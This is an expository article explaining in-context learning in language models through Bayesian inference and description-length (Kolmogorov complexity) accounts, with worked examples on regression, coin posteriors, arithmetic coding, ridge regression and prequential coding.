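# Kolmogorov complexity and Bayesian inference as explanations of in-context learning

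## In-context learning, probability and code length

In-context learning is the ability of a trained sequence model, such as a large language model, to learn a task from examples in its input while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. There are several explanations of why a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence learns to do this, and two draw on older theories of inference. According to the Bayesian account, the network in effect averages over the tasks that might have produced the examples, giving more weight to tasks that were common in training and fit the examples well. According to the description-length account, training makes the network a good compressor of datasets, and good compression favours simple rules, which tend to predict new data well. The two accounts share much of their mathematics, which makes it hard to say exactly where they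 disagree.

### A French prompt and a regression problem

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the term "in-context learning" its current sense when they presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. They typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 solved examples of a task, then an unsolved one, and let it continue the text. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate the idea with the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a large language model completes with "dog". The two solved pairs are the model's only indication that the task is to translate French into English.

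Such a success is hard to interpret, though. A model trained on a large part of the web has presumably seen plenty of French vocabulary, so the two pairs may only have prompted it to use what it had already learned. Brown and colleagues deliberately left this open by using the term for both learning a new task from scratch and recognising an old one. Garg and colleagues therefore built a case in which recognition would not be enough.

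Their task is linear regression. For each prompt they drew a hidden vector w of 20 numbers at random from a standard normal distribution. Each input x is another 20 random numbers, and the output y is the inner product of w and x (the products of the numbers in matching positions, added up). The prompt lists pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and ends with an x whose y is missing. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights only on such prompts. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models.

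Twenty pairs give 20 equations in 20 unknowns, which is enough to determine w exactly, so least squares reaches zero error. The transformer's error was 0.02 at 20 pairs and 0.0006 at 40, on a scale where answering zero every time scores about 1. Recalling vectors from training would not produce errors this low. The network met 32 million vectors in training, and even the best match among them would leave an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. A version trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors did about as well as the original, although the best match would then leave an error of 0.5. So this network computes an estimate from the pairs in the prompt. This is good evidence for a small transformer on linear functions, but it doesn't show how much of a large language model's few-shot performance works the same way.

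### Two levels of learning

Learning happens at two levels. During training, an optimiser changes the weights over many prompts, each with its own dataset. Brown and colleagues call this the outer loop. Within a single prompt, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes as it processes the prompt. This is the inner loop, which they call "in-context learning". The two loops together are a form of meta-learning, which means training on many datasets so that the system learns how to learn from a new one.

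*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a version of the regression problem small enough to do by hand. The rule is y = wx, where w is a single number, and the prompt contains two (x, y) pairs. Least squares estimates w as (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) / (x₁² + x₂²). For the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), this gives 15/5 = 3, so the answer for x = 4 is 12. For the pairs (1, −2) and (2, −4), it gives −2, so the answer for x = 4 is −8. A network that solves both prompts uses the same weights each time. The weights hold the formula, or something that behaves like it, while each value of w exists only in the activations while the network processes that prompt.

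*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the description-length account, describes the weights as defining a learner, a procedure that turns the data seen so far into a predictive model. The activations encode the model that the learner has fitted. In this literature, "model" can therefore mean either the network or the rule that the network has inferred from the prompt. When Elmoznino and colleagues argue that in-context learning favours simple models, they mean the inferred rule, since a network with billions of weights is not itself simple.

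Researchers also use "in-context learning" more broadly. Brown and colleagues' definition includes tasks that the user describes in plain language. Lampinen (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, treats learning from solved examples as a narrow part of a range that begins with basic language abilities, such as matching a pronoun to its referent. *Nested Learning* (2025) applies the term to any adaptation to a context, whatever the network's architecture. The dispute between the two accounts is narrower, so "in-context learning" here has the meaning that Elmoznino and colleagues give it, which is inferring a statistical model from data in the prompt, as opposed to following instructions.

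### Tasks, priors and posteriors

A task is a rule or probability distribution that generates one dataset or sequence. In the regression experiment, each vector w defines a task. The task distribution is the probability distribution that tasks come from, which in that experiment is the 20-dimensional normal distribution. A meta-dataset is a finite collection of datasets, one per task. Elmoznino and colleagues, for instance, trained networks on 10,000 tasks with 1,000 data points each. A meta-dataset may or may not have been generated from a task distribution. In a synthetic experiment, the experimenter chooses the task distribution, but nobody chose one for the text of the web, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

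The examples in a prompt rarely determine the task by themselves. In the 20-dimensional regression problem, infinitely many vectors w fit ten pairs perfectly but give different values for the next y. Zhao points out more generally that any finite prompt is compatible with many rules, so a prediction always depends partly on an assumption about which rules are likely.

In Bayesian statistics, that assumption is expressed as a prior, which gives each task a probability before any data from the current sequence are seen. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of each task given the data, by multiplying each task's prior probability by the probability that the task gives to the data, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The posterior predictive is the average of the tasks' own predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

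A bag holds two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads with probability 3/4, the other with probability 1/4. Someone draws a coin, tosses it and gets heads. The posterior probability that the coin is the heads-heavy kind rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the posterior predictive probability of a second head is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. No coin in the bag has that probability of heads; it reflects uncertainty about which kind was drawn. After ten heads in a row, the odds are 59,049 to 1 in favour of the heads-heavy kind, and the predicted probability of another head is almost 3/4. The predictor has learned from the sequence while using the same procedure throughout.

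The log loss of such a prediction is minus the logarithm, here always in base 2, of the probability that the predictor gave to what occurred. In the coin example, the first head had probability 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit, and the second had probability 5/8, for a loss of 0.68 bits. Someone who knew from the start that the coin was heads-heavy would lose 0.42 bits on each head. Language-model training minimises the sum of these losses over the positions in a text. Garg and colleagues minimised squared error instead, but the difference is small because squared error is log loss, up to a constant and a scale factor, for a predictor that puts a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess.

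### Why a probability amounts to a number of bits

The bits in log loss are actual bits of code length, because arithmetic coding can turn a predictor that gives an event probability p into a code that spends about −log₂ p bits on that event. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, work through an example with three symbols, A, I and X.

A sender wants to transmit the word AIXI to a receiver who has the same predictive model. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first symbol: 0.45 for A, 0.3 for I and 0.25 for X. The first symbol is A, so the sender keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. The sender then divides that interval in proportion to the probabilities for the second symbol given that the first was A, which are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The second symbol is I, so the sender keeps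 the interval from 0.09 to 0.36. After two more rounds, the remaining interval runs from 0.322 to 0.341. Its width, 0.019, is the product of the probabilities of the four symbols, which is the probability the model gave to the whole word.

The sender now needs to point to that stretch in binary. Each bit selects half of the current interval, with 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper. The seven bits 0101010 select an interval that lies wholly inside the stretch. The receiver repeats the divisions with the same model and recovers the word AIXI. As ordinary text, the word would take four bytes, or 32 bits.

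Each bit halves the interval, so narrowing it to width p takes about log₂(1/p) = −log₂ p bits. For AIXI that is 5.7 bits. Rounding to a whole number of bits adds less than two bits to the entire message, regardless of its length. A single symbol can therefore be assigned a fraction of a bit. For example, the I after A has probability 0.6 and adds 0.74 bits.

A network's total log loss on a text is therefore the length of the text in a code built from that network. A worse predictor gives a longer code, and the expected length is lowest when the predictor's probabilities match those of the source. Delétang and colleagues point out that the standard training objective for language models is already to maximize compression.

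However, the receiver must have the network too. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its size. Adding the weights, at two bytes each, brings the total to about 14 times the size of the original text.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Log loss is always relative to some predictor. Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to measure the information in an object without choosing a predictor first. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts:

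K(x) = min { length(r) : U(r) = x }

Here r ranges over binary programs and U is a fixed universal machine, which can run any program. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x, although the constant can matter for short strings. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, contrast a string of 10,000 ones with random strings. A one-line loop prints the ones, and the only part of that program that grows with the string is the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits to write in binary. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that lists the outcomes, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more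 than 10 bits shorter than itself. A string can still look random and have a short program, as the digits of π do.

Strings with some statistical regularity fall between these extremes, and for them K and log loss are close. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a typical record of 10,000 tosses has a Kolmogorov complexity of roughly 4,700 bits, which is also about the log loss of a predictor that assigns heads a probability of 0.9 on each toss. More generally, a dataset's log loss under a predictor is an upper bound on the dataset's conditional complexity given that predictor, up to a small constant for the decoding program. The 8.9% figure for Llama 2 is a conditional bound of this kind.

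No program can compute K for every string. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) gives a short proof by contradiction, which runs roughly like this. If a routine for computing K existed, a program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. This program needs to contain only the routine and the number one billion, so it is far shorter than a billion bits (if the routine is very long, a larger number can be used). But no program that short can print a string of that complexity.

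The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of x. Compressing a file with gzip gives such a bound, and a better compressor may give a tighter one, but there is no general way to tell whether a bound is close to the true value. Evidence that a learning method favours low Kolmogorov complexity can therefore only concern a computable stand-in. Elmoznino and colleagues use prequential code length, which is the total log loss on a dataset when each item is predicted from the items before it.

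### What the dispute is about

The disagreement over in-context learning resembles an older contrast between two theories of information. Claude Shannon's theory measures the average message length under a code designed for a random source with known probabilities. Andrei Kolmogorov wanted a measure for individual objects. In a passage quoted in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008), he grants that probabilities suit a stream of congratulatory telegrams but doubts that they suit a novel, because it is unclear what population of novels it would be a random draw from. The two measures can differ greatly. For example, a source that sends only one of two novels has an entropy (Shannon's average) of at most one bit, however complex each novel is. Entropy and expected Kolmogorov complexity roughly agree when the data come from a computable distribution that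 is simple to describe.

The Bayesian and code-length accounts of in-context learning both accept the next-token training objective but explain its success differently. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from a distribution over tasks. In their setting, each training document has a hidden concept that a network must infer to predict the document well, and a prompt full of examples triggers the same inference. Elmoznino and colleagues start from code length. Minimising the loss over many datasets produces a learner that compresses new ones, and they argue that it does so by fitting simple models. They say this requires neither a well-defined distribution over tasks nor a prior, and so generalises the Bayesian account, which they still call useful and complementary to their own. But code lengths and probabilities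 convert into each other. A code that uses fewer bits for some datasets than for others implicitly assigns those datasets higher probability, so it is not obvious that the code-length account avoids a prior by leaving it unstated.

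## The Bayesian account of in-context prediction

The Bayesian account rests on a property of the training objective. If each training sequence comes from a task drawn at random from a prior, the posterior predictive has the lowest possible expected log loss, so a network that trains well must closely approximate it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) made this argument for networks with memory a year before GPT-3 appeared.

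### Why log loss favours the posterior predictive

Write w(θ) for the prior probability of task θ, and P(s|θ) for the probability that task θ gives to a whole sequence s. Training picks a task according to w and then a sequence from that task. Taken together, the training sequences follow the Bayesian mixture

M(s) = Σ w(θ) P(s|θ), summed over tasks θ.

Let q(s) be the probability that the network gives to s, which is the product of its predictions for each item in turn. The expected log loss weights −log q(s) by w(θ) P(s|θ) and adds up over all tasks and sequences. Since q(s) does not depend on θ, the sum over tasks can come first, which leaves

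expected log loss = −Σ M(s) log q(s), summed over sequences s.

Adding and subtracting log M(s) inside the sum splits it into two parts:

expected log loss = H(M) + D(M‖q).

H(M) is the entropy of the mixture and is the same for every network. D(M‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log [M(s)/q(s)] over sequences drawn from M. It is the average number of extra bits that a code built from q needs compared with a code built from M. It is never negative and is zero only if q equals M, so M is the best possible predictor. The probability M gives to the next item is M of the sequence with that item added, divided by M of the sequence so far. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is the posterior predictive.

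Averaging over the possible tasks is better than committing to the most likely one. In the bag described earlier, half the coins land heads with probability 3/4 and half with probability 1/4. For two tosses of one coin, the posterior predictive gives each side 1/2 on the first toss and gives a repeat 5/8 on the second, for an expected loss of 1.954 bits. A predictor that answers 1/2 both times loses 2 bits. One that commits to the likelier kind of coin after the first toss gives a repeat 3/4 and has an expected loss of 2.009 bits, which is worse than ignoring the first toss.

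This derivation does not require the network to store a prior or calculate a posterior. The loss depends only on the sequences, and the prior enters through how often each kind of sequence appears in training. Ortega and colleagues call the result amortised inference, because training does the work of the Bayesian update in advance, producing a function that maps past items to a prediction. They illustrate this with coins whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The posterior predictive probability of heads is then (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), so an ideal predictor needs to keep only two counts. They trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. Its memory states formed a grid that closely resembles a diagram of the two counts, although the network was not explicitly trained to count.

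For every task θ, M(s) is at least w(θ) P(s|θ), because that term is part of the sum. The mixture's log loss, −log M(s), is therefore at most log 1/w(θ) bits more than that of a predictor given the task from the start. This excess is called the regret. For the two-coin bag, the regret is at most 1 bit however long the sequence is, so the regret per toss falls towards zero. For a task with a prior weight of one in a million, the regret is at most 20 bits.

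By the same reasoning, the best answer for networks trained on squared error, as in most regression experiments, is the posterior mean. This is the average of the tasks' answers, weighted by each task's posterior probability.

### How an unnatural prompt can select a concept

A few-shot prompt is a sequence of solved examples, which looks unlike most of the text language models train on. Xie and colleagues built a model of pretraining that accounts for this mismatch. In their model, each document comes from a hidden Markov model whose transition probabilities depend on a concept, their term for a task, drawn at random for that document. A hidden Markov model moves at random through a series of unobserved states, and each state emits a token. One concept might be the short biography, where a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation.

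Their example of a prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", on three lines. It follows the biography pattern within each line but then jumps from a nationality straight to a new name. Biographies rarely do this, so the prompt as a whole is a very unlikely sequence under the training distribution. Xie and colleagues assume that the network fits that distribution exactly. Its answer is then the posterior predictive:

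p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt), summed over concepts.

What they need to prove is that the second factor settles on the right concept even for such an odd sequence. Call the concept behind the prompt θ*, and for any rival θ take the average log-likelihood ratio over the n examples:

r(θ) = (1/n) log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ].

Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of θ, relative to that of θ*, by 2 to the power n·r(θ). If r(θ) converges to a negative value, this relative weight shrinks exponentially as examples are added. The prompt's low probability does not by itself prevent this, because the update depends only on the ratio of the prompt's probabilities under θ and θ*, and a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is unlikely under every concept.

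The jumps don't cancel perfectly. A line break might be somewhat more common under one concept than another, and a concept might make certain opening states rare. Xie and colleagues bound these two errors by constants and then state a distinguishability condition. For every rival θ,

Σ KL(θ*‖θ) over the k tokens of an example > start error + delimiter error.

The left side measures how much the two concepts' predictions differ within an example. If this difference is 3 bits and the errors total at most 1 bit, each example provides at least 2 bits of evidence against the rival on average, and ten examples cut its relative weight by a factor of about a million. Longer examples help because they increase the left side without changing the right. The wording of the inputs therefore provides information about the task, in addition to the pairing of inputs with answers.

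Under this condition, the network's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. When a rival is too close to θ* to satisfy the condition, its predictions are also close to those of θ*, and Xie and colleagues show that the remaining error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k. These results require θ* to be among the concepts in the training mixture, which is a strong requirement, and their experiments show that it is important.

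For those experiments they generated GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, from an equal mixture of five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older, recurrent type of network) and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples. For both types of network, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When they trained a transformer on documents from a single concept, extra examples made no difference. In-context learning also failed after training on random transitions, even though such data contain every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. It failed too on prompts from five concepts that were not in the training mixture.

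The accuracies below are for 64 examples of 10 tokens each and a vocabulary of 50.

| Network | Weights | Validation loss | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% |

Xie and colleagues point out that the 16-layer transformer does better on prompts than the 12-layer one at the same validation loss, though the gap is within the error margins. The LSTM predicts documents slightly worse than the larger transformers but is far better on prompts. They suggest that its structure may happen to suit hidden Markov models. Validation loss is an average over documents, and sequences like the prompts contribute almost nothing to it, so two networks can be equally close to the mixture on ordinary text and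 still differ a great deal on prompts. The proof avoids this problem by assuming a perfect fit.

GINC also reproduced two oddities of GPT-3. First, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. This is not by itself evidence against the Bayesian account, because the hidden state carries over from one example to the next, so an exact Bayesian predictor for this data could depend on order too. Second, in a variant with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, a few examples gave worse results than none, and accuracy recovered only as more were added.

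### Tests against exact posteriors

An experimenter who chooses the prior and keeps the tasks simple enough can calculate the posterior predictive from a formula and compare the network's output with it. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, made this comparison for ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. They trained ten LSTM networks for each task on episodes of 20 steps. On all 14 tasks, the trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayes-optimal agent, and training runs that had started out differently converged on the Bayes-optimal behaviour.

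They also compared the internal states. For each task they trained a small network to translate the LSTM's states into the statistics that the Bayesian agent keeps, such as counts of heads and tails, and another to do the reverse. Translating the LSTM's states into Bayesian statistics changed the predictions little. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the LSTM keeps more information than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the LSTM in different states, so the counts alone can't determine which state it was in. On the bandit tasks, even the states of untrained networks matched the Bayesian agent's well, because a large recurrent network keeps a record of its inputs even before training. A match between states is therefore weak evidence that a network works like the Bayesian agent unless their outputs match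 too.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, used this argument to build a practical method for approximating Bayesian prediction. Exact Bayesian prediction usually takes too much computation, but it is often easy to draw artificial datasets from a prior. They therefore draw many datasets, hide some of the labels, and train a transformer to predict the hidden labels from the rest of the data. They call the trained model a prior-data fitted network. It makes predictions for a real dataset in a single pass, without constructing a posterior. By the derivation above, its training loss equals its expected divergence from the posterior predictive plus a constant, so a lower loss means a better approximation.

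In one test, Müller and colleagues used Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions under which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. The posterior predictive of a Gaussian process has an exact formula. The network's means and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones, and the match improved with more training datasets. When the smoothness and scale of the functions were also unknown, there was no exact formula, but the network had a lower loss than the two standard approximations. It was also more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other. The architecture helped somewhat, because it left out information about position, so the network did not have to learn to ignore the order of the data.

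### Ridge regression as a posterior mean

The linear regression problem from the previous section has an exact Bayesian answer as well. Suppose that each component of the hidden vector w comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and that each y equals w·x plus normal noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the log of the posterior probability of w is, up to a constant,

−(1/2σ²) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² − (1/2τ²) |w|².

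The first term comes from the data and the second from the prior. Multiplying by −2σ² turns this into Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ|w|², with λ = σ²/τ², and the most probable w is the one that minimises it. Because the expression is quadratic, the posterior is itself normal, and its mean coincides with its peak:

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this formula ridge regression and usually justify it by saying that a penalty on large weights prevents overfitting. In the Bayesian derivation, the size of that penalty is the ratio of noise variance to prior variance.

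With one-dimensional inputs, the formula becomes Σxy / (Σx² + λ). For the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), least squares gave a slope of 15/5 = 3 and an answer of 12 for x = 4. If the noise and the prior both have variance 1, then λ = 1, the slope is 15/6 = 2.5, and the answer is 10. The prior assigns higher probability to slopes near zero, and two noisy pairs only partly offset it. Ten copies of the same two pairs would give a slope of 150/51, or about 2.94.

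Without noise, λ shrinks to zero. The formula then reduces to least squares if there are enough pairs to determine w, and otherwise gives the shortest vector that fits the pairs. In 20 dimensions with ten noiseless pairs, the expected error is 0.5 on the scale where always predicting zero scores 1, and no predictor can do better on average over the prior.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with textbook methods for this problem, including nearest neighbours, gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares. The main model had 16 layers and was trained on sets of 40 pairs with eight-dimensional inputs. On noiseless data, its predictions agreed closely with least squares and much less with the other methods, even when the prompt was too short to determine w and the methods gave different answers. Which method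 matched best depended on the noise and the network's depth, and large networks approached the Bayesian answer.

They also proved that a transformer can do this, since a fixed number of layers can carry out one step of gradient descent or update a ridge solution to include one more example. This result concerns the algorithms a network could run, while the Bayesian account describes only the function it computes. A network that reached the ridge solution by gradient descent would fit both descriptions.

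A single bell-shaped prior is an easy case because its posterior mean is the ridge regression solution, and ridge regression was already a standard method. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) chose a prior with a less familiar posterior mean. Each task is defined by a vector with ten components. The first is +3 for half of the tasks and −3 for the other half, and the remaining nine are random. The posterior mean is a weighted average of two regression solutions, one for each half, and the weights shift as examples come in. For instance, after one noiseless example with a first input of 1, nine other inputs whose squares add up to 9, and y = 3, the odds in favour of +3 are about 7.4 to 1. The posterior mean of the first component is then about 2.3, a value that no task in the mixture has.

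The transformer's errors matched those of this average almost exactly at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues also collected the network's predictions on 20 new inputs and solved for w, the vector it was implicitly using. This vector was almost identical to the exact posterior mean. They take this as evidence against the idea that a network first recognises which task it faces and then solves it. In the Bayesian average, the two steps happen together, and the apparent recognition is just one weight approaching 1.

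In another experiment that bears on the dispute over simplicity, they trained transformers on functions made of waves of different frequencies. When all frequencies were equally common in training, the network's in-context predictions were not biased toward any of them. When low frequencies dominated the training data, its predictions were biased toward low frequencies. In this setting, the bias toward smoother functions therefore came from the prior. A description-length account would need some other source of simplicity to explain results that the prior does not.

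*Universal priors* (2026) repeats the comparison on a harder statistical problem, in which each task is itself an unknown prior. The experiment used random sets of two, five or ten priors, few enough to compute the exact Bayesian estimator. Because any two good predictors will agree on easy problems, it included only sets on which the exact estimator still makes sizeable errors. The transformer's distance from the exact estimator was small relative to those errors, which suggests that it reproduces the estimator's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

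### How quickly the posterior settles

Xie and colleagues' guarantee holds in the limit of infinitely many examples, but real prompts contain only a handful. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, give a guarantee for finite prompts. It covers any mixture of tasks, not only hidden Markov models, and allows for a network that has learned the mixture imperfectly. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure shrink. The guarantee assumes that every task has at least some minimum prior probability, that every token is always possible, that text on either side of a line break is nearly independent within a task, and that the tasks are distinguishable.

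They conclude that in-context learning in this setting is more like identifying a task than learning one, because the network already knows a finite list of tasks. In the regression experiments, the prior covers a continuum of vectors, and the same Bayesian calculation produces estimates for vectors that never occurred in training. The account therefore covers both identifying and learning tasks, which Brown and colleagues put under one name, and the prior determines which of the two a given case resembles.

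Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, combine the two in one model, where a prompt first draws a type of task, such as linear or non-linear regression, and then a particular function of that type. They start from the squared-error version of the identity derived above:

risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the network's answer and the posterior mean. More or better training can reduce this gap, but only more examples can reduce the posterior variance, which is the uncertainty that remains after the examples.

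For a simplified transformer that averages over its examples with equal weights, they prove that the Bayes gap has an upper bound of roughly

m^(−2a/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N.

N is the number of training prompts, p is their length, m is the number of features the network computes, d is the dimension of an example (input plus answer), and a is a measure of how smoothly the posterior mean varies with the examples. More features let the network approximate the posterior mean more closely, but they also require more data. The paper also shows that the part of the posterior variance due to uncertainty about the type shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each new example is, on average, evidence against every wrong type. The rest of the variance is no larger than the worst-case error of the best method when the type is known from the start. In this model, the first few examples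 therefore mostly identify the type of problem, and later ones improve the estimate within that type.

The experiments used a standard GPT-2 architecture and two types of task with exact posteriors. The network tracked the exact mixture prediction and, after a few examples, came close to a predictor given the task type. A formula with both N and p explained 91% of the variation in the Bayes gap, compared with 3% or less for formulas with only one of them. The "provably" in the title refers to a bound that applies only to the simplified transformer and to the weights with the lowest training loss. The bound doesn't show that ordinary training finds those weights.

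Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, drop the assumption that the examples are independent and ask how the shape of the prior affects the speed of learning. After T examples from a task θ*, they bound the posterior's average divergence from that task by

C · log(1/π(θ*)) / T, plus terms of order log T / T that hardly depend on the prior.

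Here π(θ*) is the prior density at the true task, and C is a constant that depends on the divergence measure. The regret bound also contains the logarithm of one over the prior, but it covers the total over the whole sequence, while this result concerns the posterior after the last example. If the prior gives θ* no weight, the error may not vanish.

Under a normal prior, the density falls off so fast that the leading term in this result grows with the square of the task's distance from the centre, so it is a hundred times as large for a task 100 units out as for one 10 units out. Under Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails, it is only about twice as large. However, a finite sample of tasks represents heavy tails poorly. Azizian and Hasan also bound the gap between training error and error on new tasks, and this bound gets worse as the tails get heavier and as the items in a sequence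 depend more on each other. In their regression experiments, heavy-tailed training helped on tasks far from the centre when training tasks were unlimited, but not when there were few. On sequences with strong long-range dependence, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error, while it barely changed the error on sequences with weak dependence.

A finite set of training tasks also makes "the prior" ambiguous. It could be the equal mixture of the N training tasks or the wider distribution from which they came, and these imply different predictions. Strictly, predictions based on the first give a lower training loss. Azizian and Hasan's bound gives conditions under which the trained network must also do well under the second, and experiments on regression have found that networks switch from the first to the second as N grows.

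### What the account predicts and what it assumes

Once the prior is known, the Bayesian account has nothing left to adjust. The noise and prior variances determine the ridge penalty, the mixture proportions determine how far an ambiguous example moves the answer, and the frequencies in the training data determine which functions the network will prefer. An experimenter can write down all of these predictions before training begins, so the tests above could easily have failed. The best evidence for the account is that its predictions matched the results for both recurrent networks and transformers, as one would expect if the objective explains the behaviour and the architecture matters less.

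The predictions depend on a task distribution, a network with enough capacity to represent the posterior predictive, and training that comes close to the minimum loss. Mikulik and colleagues say that the last two conditions may not hold in more complex domains. Even a low loss leaves a network's behaviour almost unconstrained on prompts that are very rare under the mixture, because D(M‖q) weights each sequence by its probability under the mixture. Panwar and colleagues found that transformers trained on sufficiently diverse tasks can solve tasks to which the training prior gives no weight, which exact inference under that prior would not do.

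For large language models, nobody can write down the distribution of tasks behind the text of the web, or its entropy, so nobody can calculate the posterior predictive or measure how far a model's loss lies above the minimum. The case that these models approximate Bayesian inference rests on the general argument and on analogy with small networks. Researchers can still test directly whether a model has the properties that every posterior predictive must have whatever its prior, such as consistency between its predictions at successive steps.

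## The description-length account of in-context prediction

Elmoznino and colleagues base their account on the compressed length of a collection of datasets. They argue that the shortest description of a dataset consists of a simple model plus whatever the model leaves unexplained. A learner that predicts each item from earlier ones can approach the compressed length without measuring how simple its models are, and next-token training searches for such a learner. Parts of this argument are exact, but the conclusion that in-context learners infer simple models depends on an informal step.

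### Describing a dataset in two parts

A sender wants to transmit a long record of coin tosses and expects that one of nine coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, will fit it well. The sender can't use the code for the best-fitting coin alone, because the receiver doesn't know which coin that is. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* solves this with a two-part code. The first part names the coin, which takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and the second encodes the tosses using that coin's probabilities. The minimum description length principle, which goes back to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, is to prefer the model that gives the shortest total code length.

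With Kolmogorov complexity, the sender can choose from all computable distributions. Naming a distribution p then takes K(p) bits, the length of the shortest program for it, and encoding the dataset D takes another −log₂ p(D) bits. Elmoznino and colleagues begin with the equation

K(D) = K(p) − log₂ p(D),

where p is the distribution that generated D. Their ideal learner picks the model that minimises the right-hand side. The second term is the training error and the first is a penalty on complexity, so this learner accepts a more complex model only if the model saves more bits on the data than it takes to describe. Ordinary training minimises the error alone, usually with some substitute for the penalty, such as a charge on large weights. No program can implement the ideal learner exactly, because K is uncomputable.

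The equation is an approximation. Naming p and then encoding D is one way to describe D, so K(D) is at most the right-hand side, up to a constant. The lower bound is weaker. According to *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), the average of K(D) over datasets from p is at least the entropy of p, which leaves a range about K(p) bits wide for that average. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a source that always emits the same complex string. Its entropy is zero and K(D) is about K(p), which puts it at the top of the range.

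A short dataset from a complex source can take far fewer bits to describe than the source itself. Suppose a coin's bias has so many arbitrary digits that it takes 1,000 bits to describe. A record of 20 tosses still takes little more than 20 bits, because a program can list them. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore require a sufficiently large dataset. But few-shot prompts are small datasets, so the equation is least accurate in the setting where it matters most to the account.

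The data must also be typical of p. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) gives the example of a run of heads under the hypothesis that the coin is fair. For 10,000 heads, −log₂ p(D) is 10,000 bits, although a very short program can print them. Large datasets drawn from p are almost always typical of p, so this condition rarely fails for the true distribution. It matters more for a wrong model, whose log loss can be far greater than the length of the shortest description.

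### Prequential coding

Prequential (short for "predictive sequential") coding compresses a dataset without a separate description of any model. *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) introduced the prequential approach to statistics, which judges a model by how well it forecasts each observation from the ones before it. As Dawid notes in the tutorial *Prequential Analysis*, no observation contributes to its own forecast, so the score is not inflated the way a model's score on its training data is.

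The coin predictor from the previous section gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). If the tosses are heads, heads, heads, tails, heads, it gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 1/5 and 2/3, for a total of 4.9 bits. The coin that fits best in hindsight, with a 0.8 probability of heads, would need 3.6 bits. The regret relative to that coin is 1.3 bits, the extra length needed because the bias was not known in advance.

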